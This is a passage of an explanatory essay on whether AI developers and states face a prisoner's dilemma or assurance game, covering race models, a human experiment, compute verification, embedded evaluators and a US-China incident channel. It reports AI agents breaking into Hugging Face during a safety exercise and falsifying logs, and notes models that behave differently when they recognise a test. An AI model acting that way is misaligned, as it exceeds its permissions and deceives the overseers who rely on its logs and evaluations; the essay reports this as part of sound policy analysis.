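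A notice period for withdrawal doesn't protect against a member that cheats while claiming to comply. Members may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. North Korea suspended its first notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect, then claimed in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day. Many governments still don't recognise its departure. Voluntary pledges usually have no notice period, and some AI companies have already withdrawn pledges they made.

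A long notice period also has a drawback, because it binds members while an outsider catches up. Finke recommends four months for a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI, since that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. That would be fairly short. Finke places it at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites Koremenos's later finding that notice tends to be longer in treaties with enforcement problems, where a surprise departure would presumably be most tempting.

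None of the treaties that Finke surveyed specified conditions for ending the whole treaty, such as the disappearance of the danger it addressed. They mainly had rules for members that wanted to withdraw. Some also had an expiry date, but a treaty with a fixed date can expire while the danger remains, or keep burdensome limits in force after the danger has gone.

### Does a decade count?

The battleship limits held for almost 15 years. If the two paint makers both maintain safety for ten years and then resume cutting it, each earns 30 in that time instead of 10. Even if one earns nothing in the tenth year because the other cuts safety first, it still ends up with 27. By this measure, a temporary agreement is an escape for as long as it lasts.

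The calculation changes if a surprise at the end can do permanent damage. A factory that goes out of business in the tenth year also loses all its later earnings. Britain lost some of its capacity to make guns and armour during the pause in battleship building, which slowed its rearmament. The promise not to fortify the Philippines and Guam left both more exposed when Japan attacked in 1941. We don't know whether an unlimited naval race would have led to war sooner.

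Some gains also outlast the agreement that produced them. The fur seal herd had recovered by the time the treaty protecting it ended in 1941, and the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty stayed destroyed, although either side could build new ones. Battleship limits had a less lasting effect because shipyards could resume building as soon as the limits expired.

Parties can also learn from failure how to make a better agreement. Swedish brewers spent a decade in mostly fruitless talks before they formed a cartel in 1894 with better controls on its members. It lasted eight years. In 1906 they tried again with a stronger industry association, and that cartel lasted fifty years.

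## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

Companies and governments competing to build more capable AI have not reached a binding agreement to slow down. The kind of agreement they would need depends on which game they are playing. In an assurance game, believable reassurance can be enough, as it was for the paint makers. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would need penalties or the threat of future retaliation.

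Misjudging the game is harmful either way. A government that relies on reassurance in a prisoner's dilemma may let its rival take the lead. In an assurance game, a government that races because it expects its rival to race gives that rival a reason to do so.

### Early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

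A simplified example with two teams shows why enmity matters. Suppose a team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the faster team wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and the first team is more skilled by 0.2. If each team thinks losing is as bad as disaster, the second will lower its safety level enough to win whenever the first's is above 0.2, because any chance of a safe win is better than none. The first team therefore sets its safety level at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

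If a safe win by the rival is instead worth 0.6, the second team will let the first win at any safety level up to 0.5. At 0.5, the second team expects 0.3 from letting the first win and at most 0.3 from overtaking it. The chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. The first is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the basic game. The paint makers' assurance game can illustrate them.

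| Factor | Example of a helpful change |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each owner thinks the other is more likely to cooperate |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation pays 5 instead of 4 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone pays 1 instead of 0 |
| Low advantage | Cheating a cooperator pays 2 instead of 3 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection pays 1 instead of 2 |

In that game, an owner would cooperate only if the rival seemed at least two-thirds likely to cooperate. Any one of the four changes in payoffs lowers that threshold to one-half. But only a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage from cheating can turn a single-round prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Under the other two changes, cheating a cooperative rival is still more profitable than cooperating with it.

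### The case for a trust dilemma

One side racing alone might be enough to cause an AI disaster. If so, the danger also makes it less attractive to race while the other side holds back. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such dangers make a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) a trust dilemma, which is another name for an assurance game. In their view, each state would rather hold back if the other does, but should race if the other races.

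A large enough prize, however, restores the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, and racing alone brings a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe it values at −100 and an 85 per cent chance of victory. Racing alone is then better than mutual restraint if the government values victory at more than about 29. A government that values victory at 20 has no reason to cheat a partner that holds back, but one that values it at 40 does, even though both agree about the danger.

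### Roussel's four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which two states each choose once between racing and pausing. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which harms both states. If a state that paused wins, there is no such danger. But racing improves a state's chances as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. Four variables determine what the states do:

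- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, $C$, is relative to the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, $\sigma$, makes it harder to predict the winner from capability alone.

Let $q$ be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

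$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)q - 1,$$

and to pause even against a racing rival if

$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{0.15/\sigma}-1\right)q - 1.$$

For equal rivals with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. If $C$ is below 1.59, each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it belongs to a wider set of cases in which both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If $C$ is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in an assurance game, the world they call Trust. If $C$ is above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does, and they call this world Safe Harmony. In the fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

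The table shows which values of $C$ produce each world in a few cases, calculated from their formulas. $W$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1 unless noted otherwise.

| | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | Below 1.59 | 1.59–8.86 | – | Above 8.86 |
| Leader ahead by 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79–4.31 | – | Above 4.31 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2 | Below 1.35 | – | 1.35–3.56 | Above 3.56 |
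| Equal rivals, $W = 0.7$ | Below 0.81 | 0.81–5.91 | – | Above 5.91 |
| Equal rivals, $\sigma = 0.2$ | Below 0.76 | 0.76–2.16 | – | Above 2.16 |

A small lead makes mutual restraint harder than an exact tie does, because the laggard will probably lose if both pause and has more to gain from racing. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can pause against a racing rival and still win 62 per cent of the time. The leader will therefore pause to avoid a less harmful loss of control than it would in a tie, but the laggard may exploit its caution.

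Sharing the winner's gains lowers $W$ and makes restraint easier, much as the seal treaty's payments did. A bigger prize makes restraint harder because $C$ is relative to the value of winning. For equal rivals, doubling that value lowers $C$ from 2 to 1, for example, which turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but argue that states increasingly take the danger seriously. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows concern, but not whether a government would give up a chance of winning the race. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe.

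The model may also make a moratorium look too attractive. A real moratorium would delay superintelligence for both states. In the model, two equal states that pause each still have an even chance of winning it, so "pausing" is closer to careful development than to stopping.

### When rivals can see and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can keep adjusting to each other. Each chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies' capabilities are at or below the threshold, but once either exceeds it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If they then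 pause, the risk remains until the threshold catches up with their capabilities.

A company's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. If both race, their profits therefore grow at $\alpha-\beta$. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$, but without the risk. Let $r$ be the rate at which the companies discount future profits, and suppose that the risk of disaster above the threshold, the hazard $\lambda$, is constant. Starting level at the threshold with a profit of 1, each company's expected total is

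$$\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}\ \text{if both race}, \qquad \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}\ \text{if both pace}.$$

Pacing pays at least as well when its denominator is no larger:

$$r-g(\alpha-\beta) \le r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The left side of the last condition is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth it gives up. If the hazard instead rises as capability moves further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one does.

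With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $r = 3$ and $g = 0.5$, the effective hazard must be at least 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, racing is worth 0.345 to each company and pacing is worth 0.4.

This condition is also the point at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing can still be one too. A company that slows down alone gives up its own growth without slowing its rival's, so it loses $(1-g)\alpha$ instead of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds this larger amount, which is 1 in the example.

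| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Only pacing |

The middle region is an assurance game. In the lowest region, both companies earn more by racing, so it isn't a prisoner's dilemma. The public might still want them to slow down, because the companies count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. This version has no prisoner's dilemma because each company immediately sees what the other is doing. In the middle region, for instance, both can follow the Grim rule, pacing as long as neither breaks away and racing forever if one does.

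Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Greater patience also helps if the hazard grows with capability. But companies already far above the threshold may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long. An agreement that would have worked early might therefore fail later.

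### Hidden progress

A company may have a much better model internally than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay, $L$, before a rival can see new capabilities. A company that promised to pace can race in secret for that long and build a lead of $L(1-g)$. Its rival may then start racing too, but can't catch up while both go at full speed.

With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing remains stable with a delay of up to 0.61 of the model's time units. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. With longer delays, both companies would still earn more by pacing together, but each would gain by cheating. Hidden progress then recreates the prisoner's dilemma, as slow detection did for the paint makers. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing remains stable whatever the delay. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten the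 delay. The model also leaves out accidents inside the company, because it assumes that a new AI poses no danger until its developer releases it.

The finding that openness helps seems to conflict with the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing more about other teams increases the danger. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found in 2024 that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. The two-team example suggests why. When a safe loss is worth 0.6, a team known to be ahead by 0.2 can justify a safety level of only 0.5, while one known to be ahead by 0.4 can justify complete safety. Learning that the race is close therefore encourages both sides to cut corners, while learning that the lead is large lets the leader be more careful.

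It also matters whether rivals can act on what they learn. In the two-team example, the teams choose their safety levels only once, so information helps them compete but can't help them enforce a promise. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to a broken promise by racing.

Their results also depend on both companies knowing exactly where the safety threshold lies. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment, cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold for disaster was. AI developers are likely to face the same uncertainty.

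### People in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100, and tied players got 50 each.

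Unsafe choices put the winner, or both players in a tie, at risk of losing everything they had earned. The risk was highest for a player who made only unsafe choices, at 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Call the maximum risk $p$. If both players always choose safe, each expects half the prize plus 1 a round, or $50 + 9 = 59$. If both always choose unsafe, each expects $(1-p)(50+18) = 68(1-p)$. Mutual safety pays better when

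$$59 > 68(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 1-\tfrac{59}{68} \approx 0.13.$$

When one player always chooses unsafe and the other always chooses safe, the unsafe player expects $121.6(1-p)$ and the safe player expects 5.4. If these are the only two strategies, the same race can therefore be several different games, depending on $p$.

| Maximum risk | The game |
|---|---|
| Below 13 per cent | Both race, and both prefer this to mutual safety |
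| 13 to 51.5 per cent | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 51.5 to 92 per cent | Assurance game |
| Above 92 per cent | Each chooses safe whatever the other does |

None of the three groups fell in the range for a prisoner's dilemma. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which makes complete safety harder to sustain. Against someone who always chooses safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that move carries only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything.

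The data supported neither of the main hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. From the second round on, people chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices in the race. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose unsafe 64 per cent of the time from the second round on.

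They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe after their rival had, which raised the odds of an unsafe choice by a factor of about 2.4 in one analysis. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind predicted unsafe choices when both players had just chosen safe, but this result was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. These exploratory results need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

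The experiment also left out the shared danger that is central to the AI debate. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid one by losing. That makes the results more relevant to a company that risks a costly product failure than to one that might cause a disaster for everybody.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Telling a model that it represented a bolder executive could raise its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

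It isn't clear that the models understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent about how a move would change the race and 17 per cent about expected payoffs. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The results are better evidence of how these models respond to prompts than of how AI companies would behave.

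### What the competitors say

In July 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support.

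These statements suggest that the four executives would rather slow down together than race together, but players have that preference in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. The games differ in whether a company would still slow down once it was sure that its rivals had. A company that planned to cheat would also want its rivals to slow down, and would have the same reason to voice support.

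Actions that require a sacrifice would be better evidence. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, and that Altman pledged OpenAI would match it. A conditional cooperator would behave this way, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

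Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. The cigarette companies faced a similar suspicion when they offered to give up television advertising. A company in the lead might welcome a slowdown that preserved its position, whatever it thought about the dangers of AI.

Another common objection is that rivals will keep racing if one side stops. Roussel and colleagues report, for example, that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute argued that pausing alone would give China an enormous advantage. This is a good argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't show which game the rivals are playing, because racing is the best response to a racing rival in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

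Some people deny that the danger exists. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, and said that the greatest risk was China winning. If he is right, the harm from losing control is close to zero, and equal rivals in Roussel's model will race.

Others doubt that being first would bring much advantage. Askell and colleagues pointed out that companies entering a market later often do better than the pioneers, and that AI development may have no finish line. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. If the winner had no advantage, both states in Roussel's model would pause even if losing control did them no harm. Doubts about the prize therefore weaken the case for racing, unlike doubts about the danger, which strengthen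 it.

Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose two equal states compete for a winner-take-all prize, and one rates the harm from losing control at 5 while the other rates it at 0.5. The second state races whatever the first does. The first would gladly pause if the second did, but it does better to race if the second races. Both therefore race, and the first can't prevent this by proving its good intentions. It would have to convince the second that the harm is at least 1.59, or find a penalty large enough to make racing unprofitable.

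## Can AI developers and states check on one another?

A company that wants to slow down along with its rivals has to know whether they are slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough delay in seeing a rival's progress can make both companies break an agreement they would otherwise keep. An agreement to limit or pace AI might cover the computing power developers use for training, the models they use internally before release, their safety tests, and serious incidents.

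| To be checked | Visible from outside | Needs access | No current method can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip sales, large data centres, power supply | Records of what the chips did | How much better algorithms have raised the capability a given amount of computing can produce |
| Internal models | Very little | Weights, logs, internal tools, staff | That nobody has found a better training method |
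| Safety tests | Published results | The model itself, to repeat the tests | That the model will behave the same way in use |
| Incidents | Harm that victims notice | Logs and staff | That the developer has noticed every incident |

### From chips to training runs

Developers measure training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) reports that proposals often suggest closer scrutiny for training runs above $10^{25}$ operations, or for data centres that can perform $10^{20}$ a second. If one chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, such a data centre needs 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts, about as much as a small power station produces. Satellites can photograph a site of that size. Only a few companies make the most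 advanced chips, so officials could also count the chips they sell.

However, the size of a data centre doesn't show what it is used for. At full speed, this one would reach $10^{25}$ operations in about 28 hours, and it could perform more than 300 times as many in a year. An outsider can't tell whether it was used that year to train one enormous model or to answer customers' questions. Even an inspector on site would need special tools to find out.

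A fixed ceiling on computing also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Suppose that each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third of what it was the year before. After two years, a run of $10^{25}$ operations could produce a model that would have needed nine times as many at the start. To keep the same limit on capability, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which a data centre with 11,000 of these chips could reach in 28 hours.

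Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the ceiling on computing whenever a model matches earlier performance with less of it. But officials can respond only to models that have been tested, and a researcher may have an idea for a better algorithm that no model uses yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Counting chips could help inspectors check the limit on training, but they would probably have to rely on staff to learn about the research.

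### Three ways to check a claim

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that others can check. For example, a developer's claim that it trained a model with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations is specific enough to test, unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other proposals show what each might involve.

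Oversight relies on people who can ask unexpected questions, such as auditors and whistleblowers. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that some governments already require developers to report on their own systems, but argues that self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks.

A developer could give the other side mathematical evidence of how it trained a model. It would record the training run and share a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Inspectors could later pick parts of the run at random and have a trusted machine repeat them. If 1 per cent of the record were false, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false part.

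Infrastructure means the chips and data centres themselves. Officials can count them, and special hardware could report how developers use them.

Proofs about training runs work better when combined with a count of a company's chips. A proof can show that the record of one training run is accurate, but not that there was no other run. If a company owns enough chips for 100 units of computing a year and proves what it did with 90, it can have used at most 10 for anything else, and auditors can concentrate on those.

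It is less clear how much of this is practical today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, although some would require major investment. Shih and colleagues say that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing, and work with governments and industry.

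Their paper also draws on past cooperation between rivals. Jeffrey Ding, a co-author, had earlier studied American nuclear-safety cooperation with China, the Soviet Union and later Russia. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), his study shows that complex safety technology is much harder to share than simpler technology. Sharing it requires close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

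### Secrets that inspectors could take home

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between detecting cheats and exposing secrets is especially sharp for AI. An American inspector at Votkinsk could look at a missile without being able to take it, but an inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, would have the model itself. Knowing how a company trained the model could also help a competitor catch up. Anthropic, for example, treats information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, but inspectors would need that information to verify a limit on training.

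Cryptography may ease this conflict. A developer can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to an outsider that the result is genuine, as Lawfare explains. The outsider learns the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit, without seeing the data. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Chinese scholar Dong makes a similar case for records that reveal tampering and show which model ran and what it did.

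Protection against tampering matters even when the company is honest. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Some recent chips can already prove simple facts about less sensitive work without revealing the data, but only on a limited scale. The most valuable models would need much stronger security. Both countries would also have to trust the machine that does the checking, which would be difficult if either built it alone. Shih and colleagues therefore discuss how to develop verification methods through research that both sides trust.

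### Are chips like missiles?

Critics of proposals modelled on nuclear arms control say AI is too different for the comparison to help. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, summarises their objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, people disagree about its dangers, and it is developing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

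These objections are weaker for chips than for algorithms, because chips are made in factories and inspectors can count them. But unlike a banned missile, a chip in a data centre is usually there for ordinary business, so inspectors also have to know how its owner uses it.

The political comparison is stronger. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal, the Baruch Plan, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to one study in Hatz's review. AI talks provoke similar suspicions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In September Trump said that China wanted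 to stop American progress because the United States was ahead, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only its developer uses it, and the danger also depends on how well the company monitors it. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

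Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already had a joint business group. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

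On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may then tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

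METR was the only evaluator at the highest level of access when the arrangement began. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord that six AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, because the accord commits companies to less than Altman promised.

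Anthropic has therefore begun to keep its promise, while OpenAI has only partly kept its own. These evaluators can reveal hidden progress to rivals only if they publish what they learn about unreleased models. They can also inform the public only about companies that give them access, and the companies still choose which evaluators to admit. The World Anti-Doping Agency has a similar conflict of interest.

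### When the evaluator is a competitor

A competitor has a stronger motive to find faults, as American inspectors at Votkinsk did. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's released models in 2025 and published the results. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had nearly reached another agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) said it would have been legally binding.

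Under a deal that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly nearing, each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data. It was unclear whether they had completed the deal before OpenAI's security incidents, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*.

The deal excluded unreleased models. That would have protected both companies' secrets, but it would also have left out the stage of development where the Hugging Face incident arose. Mutual testing could reveal a dangerous flaw in a product, but not whether a rival was secretly racing ahead. Someone impartial would also have to check the results, as when rival countries test each other's athletes.

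### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments have so far agreed to talk about AI but not to inspect each other. The first official talks between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). That November, the two countries still agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

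At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). War on the Rocks (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid accidental conflict. The two measures limit neither country's AI development and include no means of verification or enforcement.

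Such measures can still be valuable. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick warning could help persuade the Chinese government that the attack wasn't deliberate. Both governments would want to avoid an accidental war, so each would have some reason to believe the other. They have much less reason to believe an unverified promise to slow down, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

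Through notification, a government learns only what its rival chooses to report. Suppose a country has ten serious incidents a year and reports six. The other government can't tell from the reports whether there were any more. But if it has a 30 per cent chance of discovering each incident by its own means, it has a 76 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four that its rival left out. New START combined notifications with inspections so that each side could check what the other reported.

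Even notification requires agreement on what to report. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a Straits Times report published before the November summit, quotes an investor who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who on each side would respond.

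The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA (2026), and the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks in Shenzhen to cover ways for the governments to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced models.

Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. His account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* doesn't mention the incident channel. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans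 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained by 28 November how it would monitor compliance. This would be harder than checking a limit on AI training, because a military decision involves nothing like a large data centre that a satellite can photograph. During the same visit, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

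The dialogue could still help the two countries prepare for verification before they agree on any limits. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes working groups that would include technical officials and industry representatives and would review incidents after they occur. Experts who could work through an incident together could also test a verification method on a model that neither country needed to keep secret.

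## Number of rivals, repeated play and enforcement in AI

With good inspection, rivals can tell who has broken an agreement. Whether the agreement survives also depends on how many companies have to join, whether they expect to keep competing, and what a company could lose by cheating.

### How many companies would have to agree

Five companies develop most of the strongest AI models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI). All five are American, so one legislature could bind them all. But they don't all want the same thing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The companies' main safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, doesn't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups, according to Just Security.

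Chinese developers are close behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In September Xiaomi reported that its newest model scored 46.3 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Anthropic's best. The next two models in Xiaomi's comparison were also Chinese. All three have open weights, so anyone can download them and their developers can't recall them.

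Suppose the leaders slow to a fraction $s$ of their old speed while a follower $L$ months behind keeps going at the leaders' old speed. The follower catches up after $L/(1-s)$ months.

| Leaders' new speed | 3 months behind | 7 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Half speed | 6 | 14 | 24 |
| Four-fifths speed | 15 | 35 | 60 |

A short lag therefore limits how much and for how long the leaders can slow down. It also gives each leader an excuse to leave the agreement, because an outsider will soon compete for the same customers. New competitors broke up many price cartels in the same way.

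Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The table gives this claim some support. It is plausible for a mild slowdown but much less so for a long pause.

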